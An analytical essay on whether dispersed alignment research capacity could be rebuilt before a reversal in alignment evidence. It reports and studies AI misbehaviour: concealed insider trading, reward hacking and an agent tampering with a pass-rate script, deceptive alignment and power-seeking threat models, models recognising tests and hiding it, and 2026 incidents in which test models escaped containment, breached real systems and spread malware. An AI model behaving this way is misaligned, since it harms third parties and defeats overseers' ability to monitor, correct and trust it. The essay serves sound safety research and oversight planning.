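# Warning time versus rebuild time for alignment research capacity

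## What is being compared, and why might alignment researchers disperse?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment researchers test models for deception and cheating, study what happens inside neural networks, and look for ways to supervise systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Some work at the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or small nonprofits.

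For most of the 2010s, many people in AI thought that alignment might have to succeed at the first attempt, and that failure would mean human extinction. That expectation has weakened, according to *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. The early worry was about systems that learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody had an obvious way to teach such a program human values. Developers first train today's large language models on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining, which gives the models a working grasp of words like "helpful" and "harmless" early on. Anthropic relies on that grasp when it steers its model Claude with a written set of principles.

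If ordinary training with modest extra effort is enough to produce aligned systems, many alignment researchers could do more good elsewhere, and their funders would have reason to agree. The danger is that evidence against this could emerge after the people able to respond have taken other jobs. Whether the world could bring them back or train replacements in time would then depend on how long the warning lasted compared with how long rebuilding took.

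### The case for leaving

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the AI safety nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI, set out the optimistic view in a November 2025 newsletter post, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He observed that models kept getting better at doing what their developers meant, even as developers kept increasing the training pressure. The older fear, as he summarises it, is that training rewards a stand-in for what people want, and that enough pressure on the stand-in produces an AI that values the wrong things.

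Garriga-Alonso bases part of his case on reinterpreting experiments that others had found alarming. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had a language model play a stock trader and gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso points out that the model's pretend colleagues had come close to asking for the trade. The rate of the behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and rose to nearly 100% when they added instructions that encouraged it. On his reading, the model was trying to please its bosses. That is a fair account of the experiment, but it leaves open how a model behaves when nobody has thought to discourage the behaviour.

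He takes a similar view of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training or testing by unintended means instead of doing the task. He had expected far more of it, and he believed each new release reduced it. His evidence is weakest here. One reader replied that Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 recorded hacking on 35% of impossible tasks, even when the prompt asked the model to report that a task was impossible. Another described a model that invented quotations from a document it could not read, and a long dispute followed over whether that was lying or error.

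Garriga-Alonso extends his argument from present models to future ones by a kind of induction. An aligned model can help supervise and train its successor, which is only slightly more capable and so comes out aligned too, and can help with the one after it. He granted in discussion that the world is more complicated and that the process could be unstable. He also thinks developers can tolerate mistakes along the way. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he reasons that no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because models cost so much to build and progress has been so smooth. Developers can then learn from a failure in one generation when they build the next.

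He left his job in December 2025 and told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, disagreed with Garriga-Alonso. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he described most current models as pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about later ones. The two therefore agree on much of the present evidence but differ over how far it applies to later models, chiefly because nobody has yet had to supervise systems more capable than humans.

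In reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso wrote that Hubinger's colleagues at Anthropic were doing a great job and should keep at it, while "the rest of us" should do something else. He added that it would be terrible if literally everyone quit, and that current levels of investment seemed to be working. But the current level of investment includes the people he was advising to leave, so its success is poor evidence that a smaller effort would do as well. Researchers also decide individually, mostly based on the same published results, and nobody is responsible for making sure enough of them stay.

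Alignment researchers may also have other reasons to leave. Garriga-Alonso thought the freed attention should go to problems such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the concentration of power. He warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it. In the comments on his post, researchers who shared his outlook admitted that the work felt less meaningful once they no longer saw themselves as solving an almost impossible problem. Researchers can leave for that reason well before anyone is certain that alignment is easy.

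Later events have counted against his position. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security test bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a reader commented that Garriga-Alonso's post had not aged well. It is unclear whether he agrees. The closest he has come to a retraction is an edit calling a footnote about insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post", but he probably made that remark before the incidents.

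Garriga-Alonso qualified his view from the start. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, he wrote that alignment was solved for models in the current paradigm, but that researchers still had to forecast what future systems would look like and fix their problems in advance. MATS also lists him as an independent researcher working on open-source self-alignment, so he has only partly left the field.

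Dispersal is still hypothetical, and new groups were forming in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a startup that works on alignment theory, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". In September, Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (quoted in Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). It would probably take a run of reassuring evidence for researchers to leave in large numbers.

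### The intervals on one timeline

Suppose such a run of evidence does come, and most alignment researchers move to other work during 2028 and 2029. Then suppose there is a reversal, meaning new evidence that alignment is not easy after all, or is no longer easy for more capable systems. The dates below are invented and only show how the intervals fit together.

| Invented date | Event | Interval that ends here |
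|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | A published test shows new models evading supervision | None; the clock starts |
| July 2030 | Governments, companies and funders decide to rebuild the field | Recognition lag, 6 months |
| January 2032 | The field is back at its former capacity | Rebuild time, 18 months |
| April 2032 | Point of no return | Warning time, 27 months from January 2030 |
| January 2033 | Researchers have a working remedy | Solution time, 12 months |

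Warning time runs from the first available evidence of a reversal to the point of no return, after which alignment research can no longer change the outcome. It starts when the evidence exists, even if hardly anyone understands it yet. Recognition lag is the delay between that first evidence and the decision to act on it. Rebuild time runs from that decision until the field regains the capacity it had before it dispersed. Solution time is what a field at full capacity needs to turn the new evidence into a working remedy.

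A dispersed field succeeds if

recognition lag + rebuild time + solution time ≤ warning time.

A standing field, one that kept its people and programmes, has no rebuild time to pay for, and succeeds if

recognition lag + solution time ≤ warning time.

In the example, the dispersed field needs 36 months and has 27, so its remedy comes nine months too late. The standing field needs 18 months and finishes in July 2031, nine months early. Keeping the field together changes the result only if the warning lasts at least 18 months but less than 36, a range equal to the rebuild time. With a shorter warning both fields would fail, and with a longer one both would succeed.

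The calculation slightly overstates the disadvantage of a dispersed field, because a half-rebuilt field can already start work on a remedy. It also understates that disadvantage in another respect. With few alignment researchers, fewer people run the tests that would expose a problem, so the recognition lag is probably longer and the first evidence may appear later. Nobody can know the date of the point of no return in advance, so the people deciding whether to rebuild would have to act without knowing how much of the 27 months remained.

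### Full and partial dispersal

In a full dispersal, most alignment researchers leave the field, whether they work at AI companies or elsewhere. In a partial dispersal, the AI companies keep their teams while the outside groups close. Garriga-Alonso's advice, if followed, would lead to something near the partial case. Ordinary commercial pressure would too, because a company needs models that do what customers ask whether or not it worries about superintelligence.

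The difference matters for rebuild time because a field that kept its company teams could rebuild from people with access to the most capable models and the computers that run them. It would still lose the outside researchers who check the companies' claims, some of the more speculative lines of work, and probably much of the system for training newcomers.

Headcount may also overstate how much research capacity a surviving team preserves. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, and say it now focuses more on getting its work into production. That is a sensible use of a company team, but staff working on current products may not have kept up the research that a reversal would call for. Returning them to that research would be faster than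 hiring a new team, but it would still take time.

### How many people the field has to lose

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, where one FTE is one person's full-time work. His 2025 estimates were about 600 and 500.

He built the technical figure from a list of 70 organisations, 67 of which are still active and have 604 FTEs between them. For each organisation he looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and its people's publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the large companies he worked partly from research agendas and published output, and counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The average is nine FTEs per organisation, and Google DeepMind alone accounts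 for 30, so most of the others must be very small. A few funders could therefore close many of them with a few decisions.

McAleese then fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025, which gave annual growth of 21% in technical FTEs and 24% in organisations. The 21% is probably too low for recent years, because his model assigns every organisation its present headcount from the year it was founded, which inflates the early totals and flattens the curve. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the model in 2010. When a reader who remembered the field in 2015 put it at no more than 30 people, against about 50 in the model, McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His two counts, 300 and 600 three years apart, imply growth of about 26% a year.

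Several readers thought that the 2025 total was also too low. One put the Google DeepMind team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the two counts, with the 2016 estimate going from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. This reader inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations to the list but had also changed the model, so only part of the rise reflects people he had missed. He accepted that company staff who work on safety some of the time could add substantially to the total.

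Other errors overstate the count. One organisation appeared in the list twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. More important, "technical AI safety" is a wider category than alignment and includes, for instance, work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The number of people working on alignment in the strict sense could be well under 600 even if McAleese missed several hundred others.

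No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. Extrapolating from his growth rate gives a technical total of around 730, but this doesn't account for how the summer's events affected hiring.

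## How could evidence that alignment is easy reverse?

In the invented timeline, warning time began when researchers published a test showing that new models evaded supervision. A real reversal might have a less clear start. Good behaviour in weaker systems could fail to carry over to stronger ones in several ways, which would give different amounts of notice. If behaviour worsened a little with each new model, researchers would see a series of small warnings. If it collapsed all at once, the only warning might come close to the point of no return. Models could also behave well when observed and badly otherwise, in which case warning time might never begin, because it starts only when evidence exists.

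### When people can no longer check the work

Developers align today's models largely by having people check records of what a model did for problems, then adjusting the training until those problems go away. Hubinger thinks this makes it fairly easy to supervise systems less capable than people. The method stops working at the superhuman threshold, the capability level above which humans can no longer reliably check an AI system's work. Above that level, a system may do things too complex for a reviewer to follow, or make mistakes too subtle to notice.

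The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the world had about 300 alignment researchers, warned that current techniques relied on human supervision and that some would predictably fail for superhuman systems. Hubinger argued in late 2025 that models had not yet reached the threshold where this happens, so the success of ordinary training below it is weak evidence about what happens above it. Reviewers did sometimes need a model's help with a long record, but only because of its length.

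People would probably lose the ability to check AI work in some fields before others. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that software can verify a formal mathematical proof with certainty, and that a chess program can always detect a win. There is no such check for law, military strategy or running a company. Human checking would probably fail earlier in those fields, so the change would be gradual. It would also be hard to see, because reviewers can't count the mistakes they miss, and developers would keep training away the ones they catch. Measured behaviour could keep improving while actual behaviour got worse.

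### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares, gives the best-known account of a sudden reversal, which it calls the "sharp left turn". Soares is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long thought alignment hard. He imagined a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and they answer moral questions well. The team decides that "this alignment thing sure was easy". Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Its abilities carry over but its acceptance of shutdown does not, and it starts wanting to deceive its operators when that is useful.

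On this account the system behaved well only while it could gain nothing by behaving badly. A system that can carry out plans in the real world has more to gain from resisting removal than a character in a video game does, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Soares expects abilities to generalise because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, whatever the system is trying to do, but he sees no similar force pulling its goals towards those of its developers. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left descendants and so gave humans hunger and a desire for sex. Once people could reason about their situation, they kept the desire for sex but invented contraception, which let them satisfy it without having children.

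Soares predicted that systems would do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already in. Large gains in capability since 2022 have not brought the collapse he described. This counts only slightly against his view, since he tied the turn to a system able to threaten the whole world more or less on its own.

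Critics have mostly attacked the analogy with evolution, a slow process that built a much faster one, human learning. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejected the inference that AI training will do the same. People pulled ahead of other animals partly because they pass ideas to one another efficiently. As Byrnes summarises Pope's case, language models already take in human ideas in bulk, so they have no comparable jump left to make. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that Pope wanted to exclude evolution as any kind of evidence merely because researchers can explain one episode of it. The same rule would exclude most arguments from historical cases.

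Beren Millidge, another critic, argued the reverse of Soares's claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes's example is that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system that had learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do.

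Byrnes is between the two camps, though closer to Soares. He too thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he argues that a system that generates ideas, keeps the sound ones and builds on them will keep creating options its developers never foresaw, and he doubts that a learned wish to be obedient or helpful would survive many rounds of this. He expects the change to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years, and expects the world to waste that time. In the invented example, a two-year warning would be long enough for the standing field, which needed 18 months, but too short for the dispersed one, which needed 36. That assumes the first evidence would appear at the start of the two years.

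### Training that rewards power-seeking

Soares's turn follows from general ability, whatever the training. Hubinger worries most about one particular kind of training. Developers already use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. He describes four steps by which long tasks could turn this into a source of misalignment:

1. Companies train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long period, such as running a business, because the results are worth a lot of money. Resources and influence help with such tasks, so the training rewards acquiring them.
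2. With enough of this training, the model becomes a consistent agent that pursues long-term goals.
3. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned during training, since that protects their goals until release.
4. Once a model is pretending, training on results no longer corrects its goals, which can then drift anywhere.

Hubinger and his co-authors first wrote about this threat in 2019. In early 2024 he gave it a 20–25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the highest for any of the three routes he considered. In November 2025 he thought developers had done little of the training in the first two steps. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model must run a business profitably, as a sign of where training was heading.

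Garriga-Alonso rejected the last two steps. He argued that developers do not pick at random from all mathematically possible agents, most of which might pretend to be aligned. They start from a model trained on human writing, and if it is already fairly well aligned before it becomes that capable, it is unlikely to pretend. He also thought the fourth step assumed that developers look only at results, when they can also read a model's written reasoning and monitor its internal activity. Hubinger replied that a human-like starting point offers little protection if training directly rewards power-seeking, because any model that scores well will have to seek power.

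The reversal would start gradually, as developers gave models longer tasks. Early models would probably grab resources clumsily enough for researchers to notice. Once developers trained against this behaviour, the same tests would show less misbehaviour, but researchers would have trouble telling whether training had fixed the problem or taught the models to hide it. The useful warning would come between the first visible misbehaviour and that training, and nobody knows how long that gap would be.

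Hubinger expects something similar with the characters a model can play. A model learns many characters from pretraining on human writing, and reinforcement learning may accidentally favour a bad one. He put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 10–15%. The bad characters so far have been easy to catch because they state their intentions in their reasoning and resort to theatrical acts such as blackmail, like the AIs in fiction. A more capable model could convincingly play a superintelligence, and a misaligned character of that kind might hide much better.

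### Models that recognise tests

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from tests, but a model that can recognise when it is being tested (an ability called evaluation awareness) may behave differently during them. If models do this, alignment may never have been as easy as the results suggested.

The most direct way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. For each model, it used up to five questions from a pool of 20, choosing those that worked best on a sample. Models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within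 each of the three commercial families the newest scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but that compares its small Haiku model with its large Opus model, so size may explain part of the rise.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question reveals what to look for. The scores also depend on the transcripts used. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use than other transcripts, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements.

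Results for open models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect, are less dramatic. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the ability to recognise a test grew with model size according to a power law. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models and found a much weaker link, with a tenfold increase in size adding only about 0.07 to the score. Training models to follow instructions mattered more, adding between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. When the study varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models dropped to chance, because they had mostly been recognising the look of an exam question.

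A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and models do not always mention what they notice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute then found the opposite trend between two later models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate at which the models raised the possibility themselves fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who monitored only the models' reasoning would have concluded that they were becoming less likely to recognise tests.

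Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six open models. In all six, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this distinction in words. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, which also differ in format, so part of the signal may be the exam-question effect that Nayan and colleagues found.

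If models stop mentioning tests, researchers would have to tell from internal activity alone whether a model recognizes a test, and Donnelly and colleagues tried to find out whether they could. They trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took itself to be under test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. However, the model printed the sign on more than 99% of questions in two standard exams but on only 5.0% and 2.6% of prompts in two tests of harmful requests. The experiment therefore mostly concerns exam questions, which ought to be the easy case.

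Whether recognising a test changes what a model does is less clear. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model took misaligned actions more often in some scenarios. Other studies link such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. For that reason, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) aims to separate recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

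Nayan and colleagues found that prompt wording could shift models' behaviour in more than one direction. One model refused outright in 16.5% of cases when the prompt presented a task as real and in 10.7% when it presented the same task as hypothetical. In a separate experiment, 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, which is consistent with models behaving well for an examiner. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, whereas models that behaved well only for examiners should have complied more often.

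These results show that safety tests could mislead, but not that models misbehave outside them. Evidence of that would have to come from real use. Some evaluators already take the risk of misleading tests seriously. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. That is a good sign for recognition lag, but noticing the problem this way depends on the model continuing to make such remarks.

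### Does misbehaviour fall as capability rises?

The studies do not show that models behave consistently better or worse as they become more capable. If more capable models reliably behaved better, that trend could be a reason for optimism despite the problem of testing.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave AI agents performance targets that they could reach by cheating, and compared models of different sizes from the same families. In one example, the agent ran a script that measured a passing rate. A model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set during training) got the true figure of 71% and stopped. The 120-billion-parameter version read the script, worked out which setting controlled the pass mark and tried other values until the script reported 100%. In other cases the larger model foresaw the result of a shortcut,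 refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. The paper concludes that greater capability can strengthen either the tendency to cheat or the tendency to refuse, depending on which consideration dominates the model's plan.

Reasoning ability also had mixed effects in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which tested ten model variants in scenarios that appealed to loyalty or self-preservation. Misalignment rates ranged from 22% to 98%, with eight of the ten above 65%. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models engaged in much less strategic deception than the standard versions, but their rate of open misbehaviour rose to about 80%. The high rates probably reflect scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the change in its form is more informative than the totals. A change from concealed to open misbehaviour would make a reversal easier to see, the opposite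 of what Hubinger expects from later models.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits models' errors into a part that is the same on every attempt and a part that varies between attempts. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy tasks but often less consistent on hard ones, and longer reasoning also made errors less consistent. If that pattern holds, failures on hard tasks would look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal, and accidents tend to leave evidence. The pattern might not survive the long-task training in Hubinger's four steps, since he expects that training to make models more consistent.

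### The case for gradual change

Garriga-Alonso thinks any reversal would be gradual and correctable. He argues by induction that each aligned model can help align a slightly stronger successor. This depends on the successor acquiring its values while it is still less capable than the aligned model, as it is for most of its training, so that the aligned model can supervise it. Those values then only have to persist as the successor improves. His starting case is Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that Hubinger also singles out as well aligned.

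On this view, failures would appear one model generation at a time, while the stakes were still manageable. The field would get repeated warnings, and developers would learn from each misaligned model as engineers do from a fallen bridge.

As evidence that the step works, he cited an experiment in which people with an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than either did alone. A commenter who had worked on a follow-up thought it succeeded because people and the models of 2022 were good at different things. In one part, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant had read the whole story, but the people were better at understanding individual passages. That advantage would disappear once models were better than people at everything. Garriga-Alonso replied that the important test was whether people and a trusted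 AI could together supervise a stronger AI, and he found the results so far encouraging.

Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and might well work. But he objected that capability grows exponentially, even if smoothly, so the absolute gap between one model and the next keeps widening and each step of the induction is harder than the last. He also worried that, because developers will use model N to design N+1, a misaligned N could sabotage that work before it is corrected.

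Another participant asked in what unit capability was growing exponentially. The unit matters because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. The participant had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, and noted that it rises roughly in a straight line over time even though its calculation doesn't use release dates. Ratings from LMArena, where users compare models' answers, showed a similar pattern. A constant difference in these ratings means that each new model beats the last about equally often. Garriga-Alonso compared this to hearing, where loudness seems to rise evenly as sound pressure rises exponentially.

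Hubinger preferred the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons have been doubling at regular intervals. The other participant thought even this suggested a constant gap between older and newer models. If an older model completes tasks of a given length in 50% of attempts, someone could split a task twice as long into two parts, and the older model would complete both in 25% of attempts. The newer model would complete the whole task in 50%, and the same comparison would hold at the next doubling. Hubinger answered that people cannot always split a task this way, and that supervising a system smarter than oneself may be a task they cannot split. He added that AI revenue, which is also growing exponentially, reflects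 exponential growth in usefulness.

The induction depends on how often generation N catches the mistakes of generation N+1 and whether that rate holds over successive generations, and neither side measured this. Even a constant gap between generations would not make the process safe. If each step preserved good values with 95% probability and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of getting through ten steps would be about 60%. Correction could raise that figure a great deal, but someone has to notice the failures first, so the induction relies on people who check each generation, and a dispersed field would lack them.

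When Hubinger told Garriga-Alonso that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, Garriga-Alonso called it a fair point that should lower confidence in his own view. He thought a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models, but that researchers could try a version now, with an older model such as Claude 3 Opus as the weaker supervisor.

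## How much notice did the incidents of 2026 give?

If developers rely on people to catch each generation's failures, it matters how quickly people catch them. During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies later published dates for what the models did and when staff found out. These dates give rough measurements of recognition lag. Much of the evidence was in transcripts, the records a company keeps of what a model writes and does, so it existed from the day of each run, whether or not anyone read it.

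### Anthropic's four incidents

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps test models. A model had to find secret information on a simulated network, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

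The first three incidents came to light in July, but the earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach, and by the next day it had found all three among 141,006 test runs. The oldest evidence had therefore gone unread for three to four months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

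The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting material to share with METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

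Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The company also had not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

There had been fainter signs. Anthropic had already published descriptions of milder forms of the same behaviour, such as Claude Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a business test. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that taught it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way and one without. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because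 employees found it more usable. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake, but it is hard to call the gap a missed warning because nobody could have distinguished it from noise at the time.

After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates because the test software was set up to provoke misbehaviour. It also found that the models took these actions only after describing some part of their surroundings as fake, which was correct because they were in a simulation.

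The newer models did better than Mythos 5 but no better than most of the older ones. Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22% and Opus 4.8 in 39%. If this test had existed in the spring, those results might have looked like the start of a bad trend. On a second test, which measured attempts to get out of a restricted environment, the rates for the same three models fell from 56% to 48% to 35%, then rose to 59% for Mythos 5. Someone watching both tests would have seen opposite trends and had little reason to expect the jump in either with Mythos 5.

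### Misalignment or poor containment?

Anthropic first described the incidents, on 30 July, as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The instructions had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The company also took some comfort from the newest of the three models, which had stopped on its own once it realised its target was real. Outside experts also blamed the safeguards. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who expected many in his field to see the lapse as "sloppy".

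A month later, Anthropic had changed its account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. The alignment problems were biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

The September assessment described tests in which researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript after editing what it could see. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had originally decided to stop, but when researchers re-ran it from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

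Poor containment still explains a good deal. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But poor containment can't explain a fifth case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

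Better isolation would have prevented the harm without changing the models' dispositions. It might also have delayed the discovery, because the July search was for models that had reached the internet.

Anthropic says that no new kind of misalignment appeared. The behaviour was more severe than anything it had reported before, but each incident involved a single copy of a model working on the task it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. It is judging its own models, though the admissions it made alongside this judgement make it more credible.

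Whether 2026 counts as a reversal depends partly on how much effort the repair takes. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular failures, which is close to what the optimists would predict. Later results support this view. On 24 November, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic released a test called Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments with useful but forbidden resources within reach. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These are large improvements, but on a problem Anthropic already knew about and in scenarios it designed, so they are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet thought to test for.

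### OpenAI's lag, and the lags together

An internal OpenAI team saw early signs of trouble in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A second alert followed on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

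| Case | First evidence | Recognition or action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | Staff find the incidents, 24 July | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic, the same incidents | April | Company names alignment problems as a cause, 31 August | 4–5 months |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 incident | January | Staff find the incident, August | About 7 months |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Late May | Company recognises the cause, 20 July | 7–8 weeks |
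| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Late May | Company announces a training pause, 18 August | 11–12 weeks |

The last figure is probably too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a late-July collection of reactions, cites an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had already paused training. The lag up to that interview is about two months.

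Anthropic was slow because nobody had read the relevant transcripts, while people at OpenAI saw the signs and judged that they could wait. OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, some of those signs could have prompted an earlier response. More monitoring would have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI's staff also needed a reason to take an alert seriously, and it is harder to give them one when most people believe that alignment is easy.

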